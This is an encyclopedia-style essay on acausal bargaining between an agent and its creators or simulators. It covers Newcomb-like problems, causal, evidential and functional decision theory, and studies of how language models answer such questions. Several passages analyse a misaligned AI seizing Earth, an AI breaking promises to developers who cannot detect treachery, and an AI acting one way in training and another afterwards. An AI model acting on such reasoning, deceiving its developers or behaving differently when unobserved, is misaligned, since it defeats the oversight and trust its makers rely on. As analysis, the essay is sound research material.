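# Acausal bargaining with one's creators or simulators

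## What bargaining without contact means

In acausal bargaining, or acausal trade, two parties each benefit the other because each predicts that the other will do likewise, with no communication between them. The idea grew out of a long argument in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, over what to do when someone else can predict your choice. *Acausal trade*, an online encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, calls it a "speculative form of cooperation". That seems fair, since the case for such bargains rests mostly on thought experiments and some mathematics.

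An agent might bargain in this way with its creator, the person or process that built or selected it and that shares its world. It might also bargain with a simulator, someone outside its world who runs a computation containing the agent and all its surroundings.

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, works through a case of the second kind. An AI whose goals its makers failed to align with their own has taken control of Earth and could take the planet apart for materials. It considers that a human civilisation that succeeded in aligning its AI may be running a great many simulations of worlds like this one, to see how young AIs behave once they have taken control. Those people might give a few of their own planets to any AI that leaves its humans alive. The AI cannot tell whether it is in such a simulation or in base reality, a world that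 nobody is simulating. Sparing humanity would earn it the reward if it is in a simulation, but in base reality it would give up one planet out of a universe.

This AI has inferred an offer that nobody made to it, based on what it knows about people. The people who run the simulations do so because they have worked out how an AI in its position would reason. Oddly, an AI in base reality spares humans who will never reward it, because the people who give the reward live in a different history. The question of whether an agent could have good reason to act like this goes back to two much older puzzles.

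### The Prisoner's Dilemma

Two people agree to swap goods in secret. Each will leave a bag at an agreed place in a forest and pick up the other's bag somewhere else, and they will never meet or deal again. Each can leave a full bag (cooperate) or an empty one (defect). Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, uses this story to introduce a game that Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered in 1950. In the standard version the payoffs, yours first, are:

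| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the other player cooperates, defecting gets you 5 instead of 3. If the other player defects, defecting gets you 1 instead of 0. So you do better by defecting whatever the other player does. The same is true for them, so you both defect and get 1 each, when you could have had 3 each by cooperating.

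Hofstadter thought this reasoning left something out. For his June 1983 column in *Scientific American*, he had asked twenty people to make one move each, which would count against all nineteen others at these payoffs in dollars. Universal cooperation would pay each of them $57 and universal defection $19. In the book that reprints the column, Hofstadter (1985) argues that if reasoning alone determines what to do, everyone who reasons well will reach the same answer. Two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither has influenced the other. The group can then only all cooperate or all defect, and everyone prefers the first. He called players superrational if they reason like this and rely on one another to do so. He held that the argument applies even when the others' answers are already in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects 49 to 39 at the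 last moment changes what she believes the other envelopes contain, without changing their contents.

Fourteen of the twenty players defected and six cooperated, so each defector received $43 and each cooperator $15. Some of the six had personal reasons for cooperating; one did not want to appear in an international journal as a defector. Scott Buresh used his own mind as a sample of everyone else's. He found himself wanting to cooperate about a third of the time, assumed that a third of the players would, and defected because that was his best reply. His prediction left out this final step, which the other players could also take.

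Superrationality applies only to players who are alike and know it. Most agents are not like their creators, so the second puzzle is closer to their situation.

### Newcomb's problem and the three decision theories

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already prepared the opaque box and gone away. She put $1,000,000 in it if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

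Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. In Newcomb's problem, let q be the probability that the opaque box is full. Taking only that box has an expected value of $1,000,000q, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000q + $1,000. The agent's choice can't change q, so a CDT agent takes both boxes and usually gets only $1,000. The same reasoning leads it to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even against a perfect psychological twin. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) attributes the problem to how CDT evaluates an act, which treats the action as independent of the agent's disposition and everything else that shaped it. A CDT agent therefore can't represent that someone else's choice tracks its own, which could matter in any game whose players model each other.

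Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the agent chooses the act that would be the best news. It weighs each outcome by its probability given the act, whether or not the act causes the outcome. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box. It also cooperates with its twin, because its own cooperation would be strong evidence that the twin cooperates.

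The logical decision theories reach the same two answers by different reasoning. The agent treats its decision as the output of a procedure and asks which output would be best, given that the same output appears wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose functional decision theory belongs to this family, compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work and both add 6288 and 1048, both show 7336, however different their designs are. An unreliable calculator or an imperfect predictor weakens the connection but doesn't remove it.

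EDT and functional decision theory part ways where a correlation has nothing to do with prediction. Suppose that smoking does not cause cancer, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In its standard form EDT has the agent refrain, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. Functional decision theory has it smoke, because the lesion contains no model of the agent and does not depend on what the agent decides. (Some refined versions of EDT smoke here too, but they also take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.)

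They also differ when the agent has already seen the other side's move, as in a variant of Newcomb's problem where both boxes are transparent. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) points out that the agent's choice then provides no new evidence about what the box contains, so EDT gives no reason to leave the $1,000. Functional decision theory still gives a reason, as does updateless decision theory, an older member of the family, in which the agent follows whatever policy would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in. An agent that already knows how its creator acted is in a similar position to one facing transparent boxes.

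Defenders of CDT reply that the predictor has arranged to pay people for being irrational, and that one can invent a dilemma to reward any foolish rule, such as always choosing the act that comes first in the alphabet. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how it decides, and that any agent is free to be the kind that predictably takes one box. They add that a CDT agent would itself accept a binding commitment to one-box if offered one before the prediction, since the commitment would then cause the million to appear. That seems right, and it narrows the dispute to agents who had no such opportunity. But a defender of CDT can agree that being a one-boxer is profitable and still deny that one-boxing is rational once the prediction has been made. A bargain, though, depends on how the parties in fact choose, and a partner who expects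 CDT reasoning from the other side has no reason to give anything.

### What a bargain requires

LessWrong's *Acausal trade*, a reference entry on a forum where much of this work appeared, goes a step beyond twins. The two agents need not be identical or similar or want the same things, and neither has to know for certain that the other exists. What they do need comes to four conditions:

1. A can model B well enough to tell how B would respond to different behaviour by A.
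2. B can model A in the same way.
3. Each makes its own behaviour depend on what it finds.
4. Both gain, each by its own standards.

In an example from the same entry, one agent's goal requires mostly time and another's requires mostly space. Each may find itself in a world rich in the resource that only the other can use. With invented numbers, an agent in the wrong world might be able to produce either 1 unit of value for itself or 10 for the other. If both work for the other, each ends up with 10. If neither does, each has 1. An agent that kept its 1 unit and still received the other's help would have 11, while its partner would have nothing. The exchange is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma, with no courts, reputations or repeated rounds to enforce cooperation.

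According to LessWrong, an agent can't gain by letting its partner commit and then cheating, because a good predictor foresees the cheating and withholds its own side. This works only to the extent that the partner's prediction tracks what the agent does. The agent has no reason to cooperate with a partner who would help in any case, or with one whose prediction would be the same whatever the agent chose. The most important requirement is therefore that each side's behaviour depend on its model of the other, and how accurate that model must be can be expressed numerically.

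People sometimes also doubt the fourth condition because they don't see why an agent would value something it can never observe. But as noted on LessWrong, people do this constantly when they care about strangers abroad or wish the dead had suffered less. The condition also requires the weaker party to have something worth offering, which is harder to satisfy.

A bargain in this sense also differs from cooperation based on resemblance alone. An agent may help others because its own choice is evidence that similar agents make the same choice, without seeking an exchange or modeling any particular partner. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a critical essay from 2026, distinguishes the two and adds that resemblance justifies cooperation only to the degree that the agents are alike.

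### Creators, simulators and distant parties

A creator acts first. It can model the agent before the agent exists, using the design or tests of earlier versions, and it uses that model to decide whether and how to build the agent. The agent shares a world with its creator and may have plenty of evidence about it, including whatever the creator wrote down. In these respects the creator resembles Newcomb's predictor. Mutual gain is the problem, because by the time the agent can do anything for its creator, the creator has usually already given the agent its existence, and the agent knows this.

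A simulator is in a much stronger position because it can watch the agent instead of having to predict it, and can then stop the program or give the reward. The incentive is therefore causal for an agent inside the simulation, and even a CDT agent would respond to it. The link to the agent's counterpart in base reality is still acausal. That counterpart behaves well because it cannot tell which of the two it is (self-locating uncertainty), so the humans around it benefit from rewards that someone else gives in the simulation. The agent has the harder modelling task, because it has to work out who might be simulating it and what they want without having met them.

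A simulator may be able to respond but unwilling to do so. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) notes that a simulator presumably has physical access to every part of the world it runs, but that the purpose of the simulation may require it to leave that world alone.

A distant party can never respond, because it is too far away for light to make the trip or is in another branch of a quantum multiverse. Armstrong's *Acausal trade: Introduction* reduces this case to agents in separate rooms. Each exists only with some probability, has its own goals, acts only in its own room, and may give up some of what it wants to provide what another wants. Bostrom describes how a civilisation could still influence distant agents by doing things in the regions it controls that matter to them, and making what it does depend on its model of how they behave. Both sides must rely entirely on such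 models, since neither will ever see evidence of what the other did. *What can we say about the cosmic host* rates this the most speculative way for civilisations to coordinate, because very different minds may follow different decision theories and so model each other badly. By contrast, a creator leaves evidence behind for the agent it created, and a simulator can observe the agent it simulates.

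### Simulating an agent and predicting it

"Modelling" covers two different activities. To simulate an agent is to reproduce its process step by step and so arrive at the same act. To predict it abstractly is to work out some feature of its behaviour, perhaps only whether it will cooperate, without going through that process. For example, you can know that a calculator will give an even number for 6288 + 1048 without doing the sum. Yudkowsky and Soares allow their predictor to run a simulation of the agent or to rely on a mental picture or notes on scratch paper.

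In Newcomb's problem, EDT recommends taking one box whether the predictor used notes or a simulation, as long as the prediction is equally accurate. CDT's recommendation can depend on the method. A detailed enough simulation contains a copy of the agent that faces the same choice with the same evidence, so the agent has to consider that it might be the copy. If it is, its choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, which gives a CDT agent that cares what the original receives a reason to take one box. Notes on paper don't raise this possibility, so an agent that finds its predictor's notes convincing may have a reason to cooperate under EDT or a logical theory, but it lacks the direct causal incentive that a simulated agent has.

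In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer formalised games in which one player can simulate another by giving up some of its own payoff. Their motivating example is an AI agent whose source code the other player knows and can run. They suggest that such accurate prediction could make trust easier to establish. An AI reasoning about its simulators cannot run them, so it can predict them only in the abstract, however thoroughly they can simulate it.

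### From superrationality to simulated AIs

Hofstadter never published a full theory. LessWrong's entry on superrationality traces his intuition into the later work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, but Gary Drescher was the first to develop it at length, basing a system of ethics on it in *Good and Real* (2006). Drescher's agents are similar enough that each can infer what the others will do from facts about itself. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, proposed in 2009, dropped the need for resemblance. LessWrong's entry on acausal trade, begun in 2012, treats such trade as a special case of that theory.

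The simulation side has a separate origin. In 2004 the philosopher Adam Elga asked what a villain should do on learning that someone has made a duplicate of him, in an identical setting, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Elga concluded that a rational villain would surrender, though he was uncomfortable with this result. In 2007 Rolf Nelson proposed that people could deter a hostile AI by promising to simulate it later. In his blog post *Adam Elga on deterrence*, published that year, he acknowledged Elga's argument as a similar approach with humans in place of AIs. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) briefly discusses the idea under the name "anthropic capture".

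The two lines met in a dispute that began in 2022, when Nate Soares argued in an essay that decision theory will not save humanity from a misaligned AI and that no simulation argument will persuade a superintelligence to submit. In a 2024 reply, Matolcsi agreed that most of the arguments Soares attacked fail, but claimed that he had passed over the strongest version, in which humans in the histories where they succeed compensate AIs for showing mercy in the histories where humans fail. By Matolcsi's account, Soares half-conceded in discussion that this version might work, and doubted mainly that the successful histories carry enough weight and that the people in them would choose to make the trade. Bostrom's manuscript of the same year widened the question from one bargain to the norms that a population of simulators and distant civilisations might share.

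*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, August 2026) provides some evidence about how existing AI systems reason in the simplest of these games. Nine language models played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and were told how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except the oldest defected essentially every time. When given a score, six of the nine always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, with most of the change between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected throughout, often giving the textbook CDT argument that the other player was separate and it could not affect their choice. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% and never above that. The models mostly justified their choices by their own payoff, and more of them argued in Hofstadter's style as the score rose.

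The results come from ten samples per setting, often from fairly small models, and two of the model families responded even to scores that were random noise. Some of the cooperation may therefore be a reaction to the word "similarity" rather than evidence of a settled decision theory. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding, from its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, that more capable models tend to hold views more favourable to EDT. If that trend continues, future systems would be more open to such bargains than a CDT agent, at least when they have reason to think that the other side's choice is correlated with their own.

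## Can an agent bargain with the people who made it?

Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is a puzzle about paying for something you already have. You are dying of thirst in a desert, with no money on you. A driver who is very good at predicting people will take you to the city, but only if he expects you to pay him $1,000 when you get there. He can't make you pay. He takes you, and you are now safe at a cash machine. Do you pay?

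Under both CDT and EDT, you keep the money, because you already know the driver rescued you, and paying can neither cause the rescue nor be further evidence of it. But a driver who reads people well leaves anyone who reasons this way in the desert. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you pay, because the driver predicted your decision procedure's answer while you were still in the desert. The case is like Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes when you can see the million. The rescue corresponds to the million, and the $1,000 you could keep to the money in the other box.

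An agent whose creator built it hoping to get something in return is in a similar position, except that what it has already received is its existence.

### The argument from creation

HonoreDB's 2011 forum post *You're in Newcomb's Box* replaces the predictor in Newcomb's problem with a creator who selects whom to create. Omega, a trustworthy being, shows you two boxes that each contain $100 and lets you take both or only Box B. Before you choose, he tells you that a god called Prometheus made you. Prometheus looked through a large set of blueprints for human embryos and created only those he guessed would grow into people who take only Box B in this situation. His foresight was imperfect but very good. Taking both boxes gets you another $100, and nobody will punish you for it.

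The case for leaving the $100 extends to any act X that a creator might want:

1. The creator built the agent because it predicted that the agent would do X.
2. The prediction was accurate because it tracked the decision procedure that the agent is now using.
3. If that procedure led to something other than X, the creator would probably have foreseen this and not built the agent.
4. By its own standards, the agent does better by existing and doing X than by never existing.
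5. An agent should choose the output that is best across all the places where anyone runs or predicts its procedure, even if it already knows what happened in some of them.

So the agent should do X, although it already exists and its creator can't undo that.

How large a sacrifice this reasoning supports depends on the creator's accuracy. Let p be the probability that the creator predicts correctly, V the value to the agent of existing rather than never existing, and c the value it loses by doing X. Before the creator decides, a policy of doing X is worth p(V − c), because the agent exists only if the creator predicts correctly, and it then loses c. A policy of refusing is worth (1 − p)V, because an agent with this policy exists only if the creator predicts wrongly. Doing X is the better policy when (2p − 1)V > pc. This requires V to be only about 6% larger than c at 95% accuracy, but three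 times as large at 60%.

Someone who follows CDT can accept the first four premises and reject the last. The agent has V whatever it does now, so it should save c. An EDT agent that knows it exists reasons the same way. The argument therefore requires FDT or an updateless theory, and accepting one-boxing in the ordinary Newcomb's problem isn't enough.

ArisKatsaris, a commenter on the post, tested the last premise with higher stakes. He imagined that Prometheus created only people who he believed would choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. If you value your life enough, the formula implies that you should mutilate yourself. ArisKatsaris would take the million. He wrote that there might be 10,000 people who choose mutilation for every one like him, but he already knows which kind he is. A CDT agent gives the same reply at the cash machine, though it is much more attractive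 here.

The fourth premise is also open to doubt. HonoreDB notes that some people would hate to die but wouldn't mind never having lived. But an AI with goals about the outside world doesn't need to value existing for its own sake. If it wants paperclips, V is the number of extra paperclips that will exist because someone built it. V is smaller if the creator would otherwise have built a different agent with the same goal.

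Creation is an easier case in one respect than Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. To be the kind of person who finds $1 million in the second box, you may have to be willing to leave the $1,000 in the first even when you can see that the second is empty. A created agent never faces the equivalent of the empty box, because if nobody had built it, it wouldn't exist to make a choice.

### Procreation and Bomb

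Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and later published his objections as *On Functional Decision Theory*. He points out that supposing FDT recommends an act means supposing that it recommends the act to everyone who has ever followed the theory. In his Procreation case, a man is deciding whether to have children, knowing that they would make him miserable. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would rather exist miserably than not exist. If FDT recommended against having children, there is a good chance that his father would have had none, so FDT recommends that he have children. A CDT agent in his place doesn't have children and lives well.

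Suppose, with invented numbers, that a life without children is worth 100 to the son and a life with them 60. Let q be the probability that his father decided by the same procedure in the same situation, and assume that otherwise the father would have had him anyway. If FDT recommends having children, the son gets 60. If it recommends against having them, he gets 100 with probability 1 − q and 0 otherwise. FDT therefore recommends having children whenever q is above 0.4. There is no bargain here, because the father didn't predict the son's choice and gains nothing from it, but the son still accepts the worse life as if there were one.

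The commenter artifax replied that the case is inconsistent if father and son are certain to choose alike. The father must have accepted his own misery for the same reason, which depended on the grandfather, and so on back to an ancestor who had no such reason. That ancestor would have declined, and the family would never have existed. Schwarz answered that he had meant only a strong tendency to choose alike, which makes it possible to be in the son's position. He added that he couldn't see how FDT agents do better in Procreation, even statistically.

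I think artifax and Schwarz are counting different people, and the same disagreement arises in the creator argument. artifax counts the lives that might never have happened, and by that standard FDT makes existence more likely. Schwarz compares people who are already alive. We can't settle which comparison is right by pointing out that FDT agents do better. Schwarz grants that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its whole lifetime would have to consider how its dispositions affect the situations it ends up in. But he doesn't think this makes an act rational once the agent is in one of those situations.

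Schwarz makes the same complaint about blackmail. Suppose you could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, with no chance of a repeat. Under FDT you should refuse, because people who refuse rarely attract blackmailers. Schwarz finds this insane, though he admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises. A LessWrong user called dxu replied that you might not be the real victim but a hypothetical version of yourself in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that your decision settles which one you are. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The suggestion can be taken literally if the other party predicts your choice by running a detailed simulation of you, but if it predicts from notes, it is hard to see what the suggestion adds to FDT.

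The philosopher William MacAskill's Bomb case is harsher. You must take one of two boxes. The left one visibly contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning to death. Taking the right one means paying a small fee. A predictor, long dead, put the bomb in the left box only if she predicted that you would take the right one, and she errs once in a trillion trillion cases. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation or any later deal. FDT recommends taking the left box because, judged before the prediction, a policy of taking it kills you with probability 10⁻²⁴ and otherwise saves you the fee, while a policy of taking the right box almost always incurs the fee.

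Defenders of FDT accept this result. They reply that the predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion cases, that this is one of those errors, and that someone who would take the left box can expect never to see a bomb in it. Some add that the choice spares an enormous number of other versions of you the minor cost. Critics answer that the story gives you no reason to think those other versions exist.

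An agent that repays its creator is in a more ordinary situation than a person who takes the bomb. The creator predicted that the agent would do X, and it does X, whereas the predictor must have misread anyone who takes the bomb. You could therefore accept the creator argument and still refuse to take the bomb, but you would need a principle that separates the two cases. The argument's last premise doesn't provide one, because in both cases it ranks acts by how good the policy looked beforehand.

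Schwarz also raises a technical objection that bears on the third premise. If an agent's procedure in fact leads to X, then supposing that it leads to something else is supposing a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they can't fully explain how to reason from such suppositions. Schwarz asks why the agent couldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that does X, which is an ordinary claim that could be true or false. That supposition would be enough in the Prometheus case, because Prometheus sorted his blueprints by kind of agent.

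### Commitments and built-in values

Another view keeps FDT's recommendations but drops its claim about rationality. As in Newcomb's problem, even a CDT agent would commit to paying the driver if it got the chance before his prediction. You could go further and commit now to doing, in any situation, whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. You would then pay the driver and refuse the blackmailer. You would even take the bomb, out of something like loyalty to your past self, though you could still agree with Schwarz that it was a terrible choice considered on its own.

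This explains the hitchhiker well, since you could have made the commitment before you went into the desert. It explains creation less well, because an agent can't commit itself to anything before it exists, and by then its creator has already made the prediction. A CDT agent that adopts the general commitment for causal reasons has no motive to extend it to predictions people made before it did so. To cover its own creation, the agent would have to honour a commitment it never made but would have made if it could, which is very close to the premise that critics of FDT reject.

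Commitment does work for later deals between an AI and its developers. If they have built the AI but are still deciding whether to release it, the AI can commit itself first, and its commitment can cause them to release it if they can see that commitment.

Schwarz suggests an alternative to both theories. A CDT agent that cares about its twin's prison sentence as much as its own will cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and one with enough pride will refuse to pay a blackmailer. A creator who wants X could likewise build an agent that values X. Such an agent would do X without a bargain, whatever decision theory it followed. A bargain is useful only to a creator who can predict an agent's behaviour but can't choose its values.

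### Evolution and gradient descent

HonoreDB used the Prometheus problem to set up a second one, in which natural selection, nicknamed Azathoth, takes Prometheus's place. You exist because your ancestors had traits that led them to reproduce. If you should repay Prometheus, it seems you should also repay evolution by having as many children as possible, and by cheating or worse when that would help. HonoreDB didn't believe this conclusion and asked readers to refute it.

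One commenter supposed that you have a 95% chance of making the same choice as your parents. You exist, so you know that they reproduced, and nothing you do now can change that. The 5% who choose differently still exist and avoid the burden of having children. Another reply pointed out that this reasoning also implies taking both boxes in every transparent version of Newcomb's problem, so anyone who would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker needs a different answer.

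A better objection to bargaining with evolution is that evolution doesn't model anybody. It produces the descendants of those who reproduced, and nothing in that process represents the decision you are making now. Several commenters compared the situation to the smoking lesion problem. Your genes may influence both your wish for children and your chance of having been born, but deciding against children doesn't change which genes your ancestors carried. One reader objected that a gene might shape the reasoning itself, in which case your ancestors would have run some of the same procedure. That would matter if they had faced the same question and thought about it in the same way, but hardly any of them can have considered whether to bargain with evolution. Another commenter thought the argument probably would work on a planet where conditions stay the same for a vast number of generations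 and no messages survive from one to the next.

The creator doesn't have to be a mind. HonoreDB imagined a physical law that fills the boxes, and also a version where Omega finds the past player who most resembles you and fills the box if that player took only one box. Both can track your decision procedure, though the second can do so only as well as the resemblance allows. With a physical law, FDT might still give you a reason to do X, but you couldn't bargain with the law because it has no preferences.

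Gradient descent trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its score on training examples. A system trained this way may or may not exist partly because of how it makes its later choices. Suppose that training includes many choices like those the system later faces, and that it can't tell them apart. Its procedure then gives the same output in both, and the output in training helped determine which system training produced. If the system can tell them apart, it can do X in training and something else afterwards. Training would have favoured it just as much whatever it did later, so its later choice has no bearing on why it exists.

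Developers who test the trained system before deciding whether to release it try to predict what it will do, as Prometheus did. The bargain depends on how accurately they can predict this.

### Developers who can't tell

Nate Soares opens his 2022 essay with a parable about Omicron, Omega's little sister. She puts $1,000,000 in box A and $1,000 in box B. She tells an agent that uses a logical decision theory that it may take either or both, and that she has already chosen whether to fill box A. The agent takes both, because Omicron, unlike Omega, would have filled the boxes whatever the agent was going to do. Similarly, such an agent defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it.

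Soares thinks that humanity is on course to be Omicron. Suppose that developers look over an AI they don't fully understand, give it a 50% chance of handing humanity half the universe, and release it because an expected quarter of the universe beats their other prospects. They would have given the same estimate to a treacherous AI that looked the same to them, and released it too. The AI can work this out later, and it then owes them nothing. By Soares's account, the relevant question is whether the developers would have refused to release this particular AI if it had been going to betray them, not whether people are better than chance at telling good AIs from bad ones.

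An obvious reply is that developers' decision to release an AI will depend at least slightly on what it would do. Suppose they release a treacherous AI with probability r, and an otherwise identical but promise-keeping AI with probability r + d. If the promise is to hand over a fraction f of everything the AI gains, keeping it is the better policy when (r + d)(1 − f) > r, or f < d/(r + d). With r at 50% and d at one percentage point, the AI could give up just under 2% of its gains and still do better by keeping its promise. That would be an enormous amount, and even a single star system would matter a great deal to humanity.

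Soares answers that a superintelligence could study the records, and perhaps scans of human brains, and become almost certain that d was zero in its own case. He puts a star system at about 10⁻²⁴ of the reachable universe and thinks an AI could become that confident, which takes about as much evidence as 75 coin tosses. An agent can consistently ignore its own release as evidence while using evidence about how its makers decided, because its policy can be to repay makers who could have detected treachery and cheat the rest. Makers with that ability would see that the policy favours them, and the others wouldn't notice anything wrong.

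*AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, an article from the research institute MIRI, compares bargaining with an AI to buying from a car dealer who is honest with mechanics and dishonest with everyone else. A working car is worth $10,000 to you and a broken one nothing, and the dealer wants $8,000. Buying would be worthwhile if more than 80% of the cars worked and you got one at random, but a dealer who sees that you can't tell them apart will bring out a broken one. Being desperate for a car doesn't help, and neither do more promises from the dealer. According to the article, the same problem would rule out a trustworthy deal even if an AI sincerely wanted one because a reckless rival was two months from building something that would destroy it too.

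The article also raises the possibility that the AI that makes the promise is not the one that has to keep it. Weaker AIs may keep their deals, according to the article, particularly if developers have trained them to talk like honourable people. But the superintelligence that grows out of such a system might feel no more bound than an adult does by a promise made at age four. Developers would have to predict the later system's behaviour by examining the earlier one, which is much harder than Prometheus's task.

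Someone might object that an AI that cheats its makers would lose the trust of others. Soares accepts that an agent would cooperate even with the rock if most of the parties it expected to meet would punish it for exploiting rocks. He doubts that such parties exist in sufficient numbers, or that trade with all of them would be worth half the universe. (He also rejects deals that rely on simulating the AI, for partly separate reasons.)

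Soares then argues that the bargain is unnecessary wherever it is possible. People who could verify that an AI will be generous because of a deal could more easily verify that another AI will be generous unconditionally, and they should build that one. Failing that, they could keep the first AI switched off unless it designed a successor that would verifiably spend 0.1% of the universe on the first AI's goals and the rest on theirs. This argument is more speculative than the parable, because recognising that an existing system would keep its word might turn out to be easier than designing one with the right values. Soares says only that he mostly expects the two abilities to arrive together. The parable doesn't depend on that. As long as developers would release the same AI whether or not it was going to repay them, FDT gives it no reason to repay them.

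### How language models answer these questions

In 2024 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues published a set of questions about Newcomb-like problems for language models. It is now a benchmark called DTBench, which Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, describes as 537 handcrafted multiple-choice questions. Of these, 407 have objectively correct answers, and the other 130 are about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it recommends taking one box. Oesterheld's group found that models that did better on the questions with correct answers tended to favour evidential decision theory (EDT) more on the attitude questions.

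That trend has continued. In the benchmark's latest figures, the correlation between capability and rejecting CDT is about 0.8 across all models, 0.97 among Anthropic's models and 0.55 among OpenAI's. The researchers don't know why. Better comprehension doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because a model's general ability still predicted its attitude to a scenario after they controlled for how well it understood that scenario. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal poll, suggests that models may have picked up the views of the people who write about decision theory online. The models in that poll all took one box, but in another informal test Claude Fable took both boxes by default and one box when the prompt told it to ignore what philosophers think.

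High EDT scores are weak evidence of whether a model would reciprocate with its creator, because EDT and FDT give the same answer to most of the questions and the creator argument depends on a case where they differ. Cooper reviewed the questions where Claude Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the EDT answer and set aside those that measure attitudes poorly. Of the 17 that remained, only two clearly separated ordinary EDT from FDT and from an updateless version of EDT. On 13, the three theories agreed and Opus disagreed with all of them. One of the 13 resembled a version of the smoking lesion where all three theories recommend the equivalent of smoking, and Opus abstained.

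Another 16 partial departures came from questions that a supporter of EDT might answer in the "CDT" way. A comment on *Opus 4.7 Part 1* gives an example. An AI assistant notices that a program its user has written will train an agent to behave more as CDT recommends, and Opus had to say whether the assistant must warn her. Opus answered no all four times, which counted as a CDT answer, though someone who rejects CDT could easily give the same answer.

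Models' answers to direct questions about which theory they prefer are more relevant to creators. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL*, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. These are stated preferences, and a model that endorses FDT in a questionnaire might still keep the money at the cash machine. The reasoning that Kundu and colleagues recorded in their Prisoner's Dilemma experiments is closer to a decision. As the similarity score rose, the models first treated the other player as independent, then as correlated with them, and then as predictable. Some used the score as the probability that the other player would match their move and calculated expected payoffs, usually assuming that a player who didn't match would defect.

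Training can also push a model the other way. After developers trained Kimi K2.6 in environments resembling a Prisoner's Dilemma against a twin, 24 of its answers on DTBench moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and two moved in the opposite direction. This may be because training scored each move against a twin whose move was already fixed, so defecting always scored higher. Such a selection process would produce agents less inclined to repay their makers, even if the makers hoped for the reverse.

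## Acting on the chance of being in a simulation

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) has no reason to return a favor to a creator that has already acted. It does have a reason if the creator predicted the agent's choice by running a copy of the agent, because the agent may then be the copy, whose choice causes the creator's response.

### When CDT recommends compliance

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) calculates how the chance of being in a simulation affects the choice in Newcomb's problem. The predictor scans a participant's brain, runs a fast simulation of the participant's deliberation, and fills the opaque box if the simulated participant takes only that box. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be the real participant or the simulation. If you are real, leaving the transparent box costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, leaving it earns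 the real participant $1,000,000. Counting only what your choice causes, the expected gain from taking one box is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. At these stakes, taking one box is better under causal decision theory (CDT) whenever your credence in being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

EDT recommends the same choice, but with a nearly perfect predictor it puts the advantage at almost $999,000. CDT counts only the effect of one chooser's decision, while EDT also counts the evidence that the other chooser has probably made the same decision.

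Neal had made the basic argument twenty years earlier, in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*. He concludes that Newcomb's problem gives EDT little support. He thinks near-perfect prediction is conceivable only by simulation, in which case CDT also takes one box. Against a cruder predictor who sorts people into categories, he thinks you should take both. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) calls predicting your choice "you-complete", because reliable prediction would require a simulation detailed enough to be another copy of you.

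The argument works only if the copy cares what the original receives. The predictor will presumably end the simulation soon after the choice, so a copy that cares only about its own fate gains nothing from either choice. If you cared only about your own fate, you would therefore choose as if you were real, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal finds it bizarre to be indifferent to what the original receives when you can never rule out being the original. An AI that wants more paperclips in the outside world easily meets the condition of caring, because the copy and the original want the same paperclips.

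It must also be possible that you are the simulation. If simulations have no experiences, anyone who is sure of having experiences can rule out being a simulation. Making a close enough copy of a human may be impossible, because quantum physics rules out an exact copy and nobody knows how much detail a person's decision depends on. Copying an AI on an ordinary digital computer is much easier. As Neal points out, a predictor could duplicate the AI's state, run the duplicate on a faster machine in the same artificial environment, and predict the AI perfectly. Developers who test an AI this way are its simulators as well as its creators. If the AI can't tell the test from real use and cares what happens afterwards, it has a causal reason to behave well that doesn't depend on FDT.

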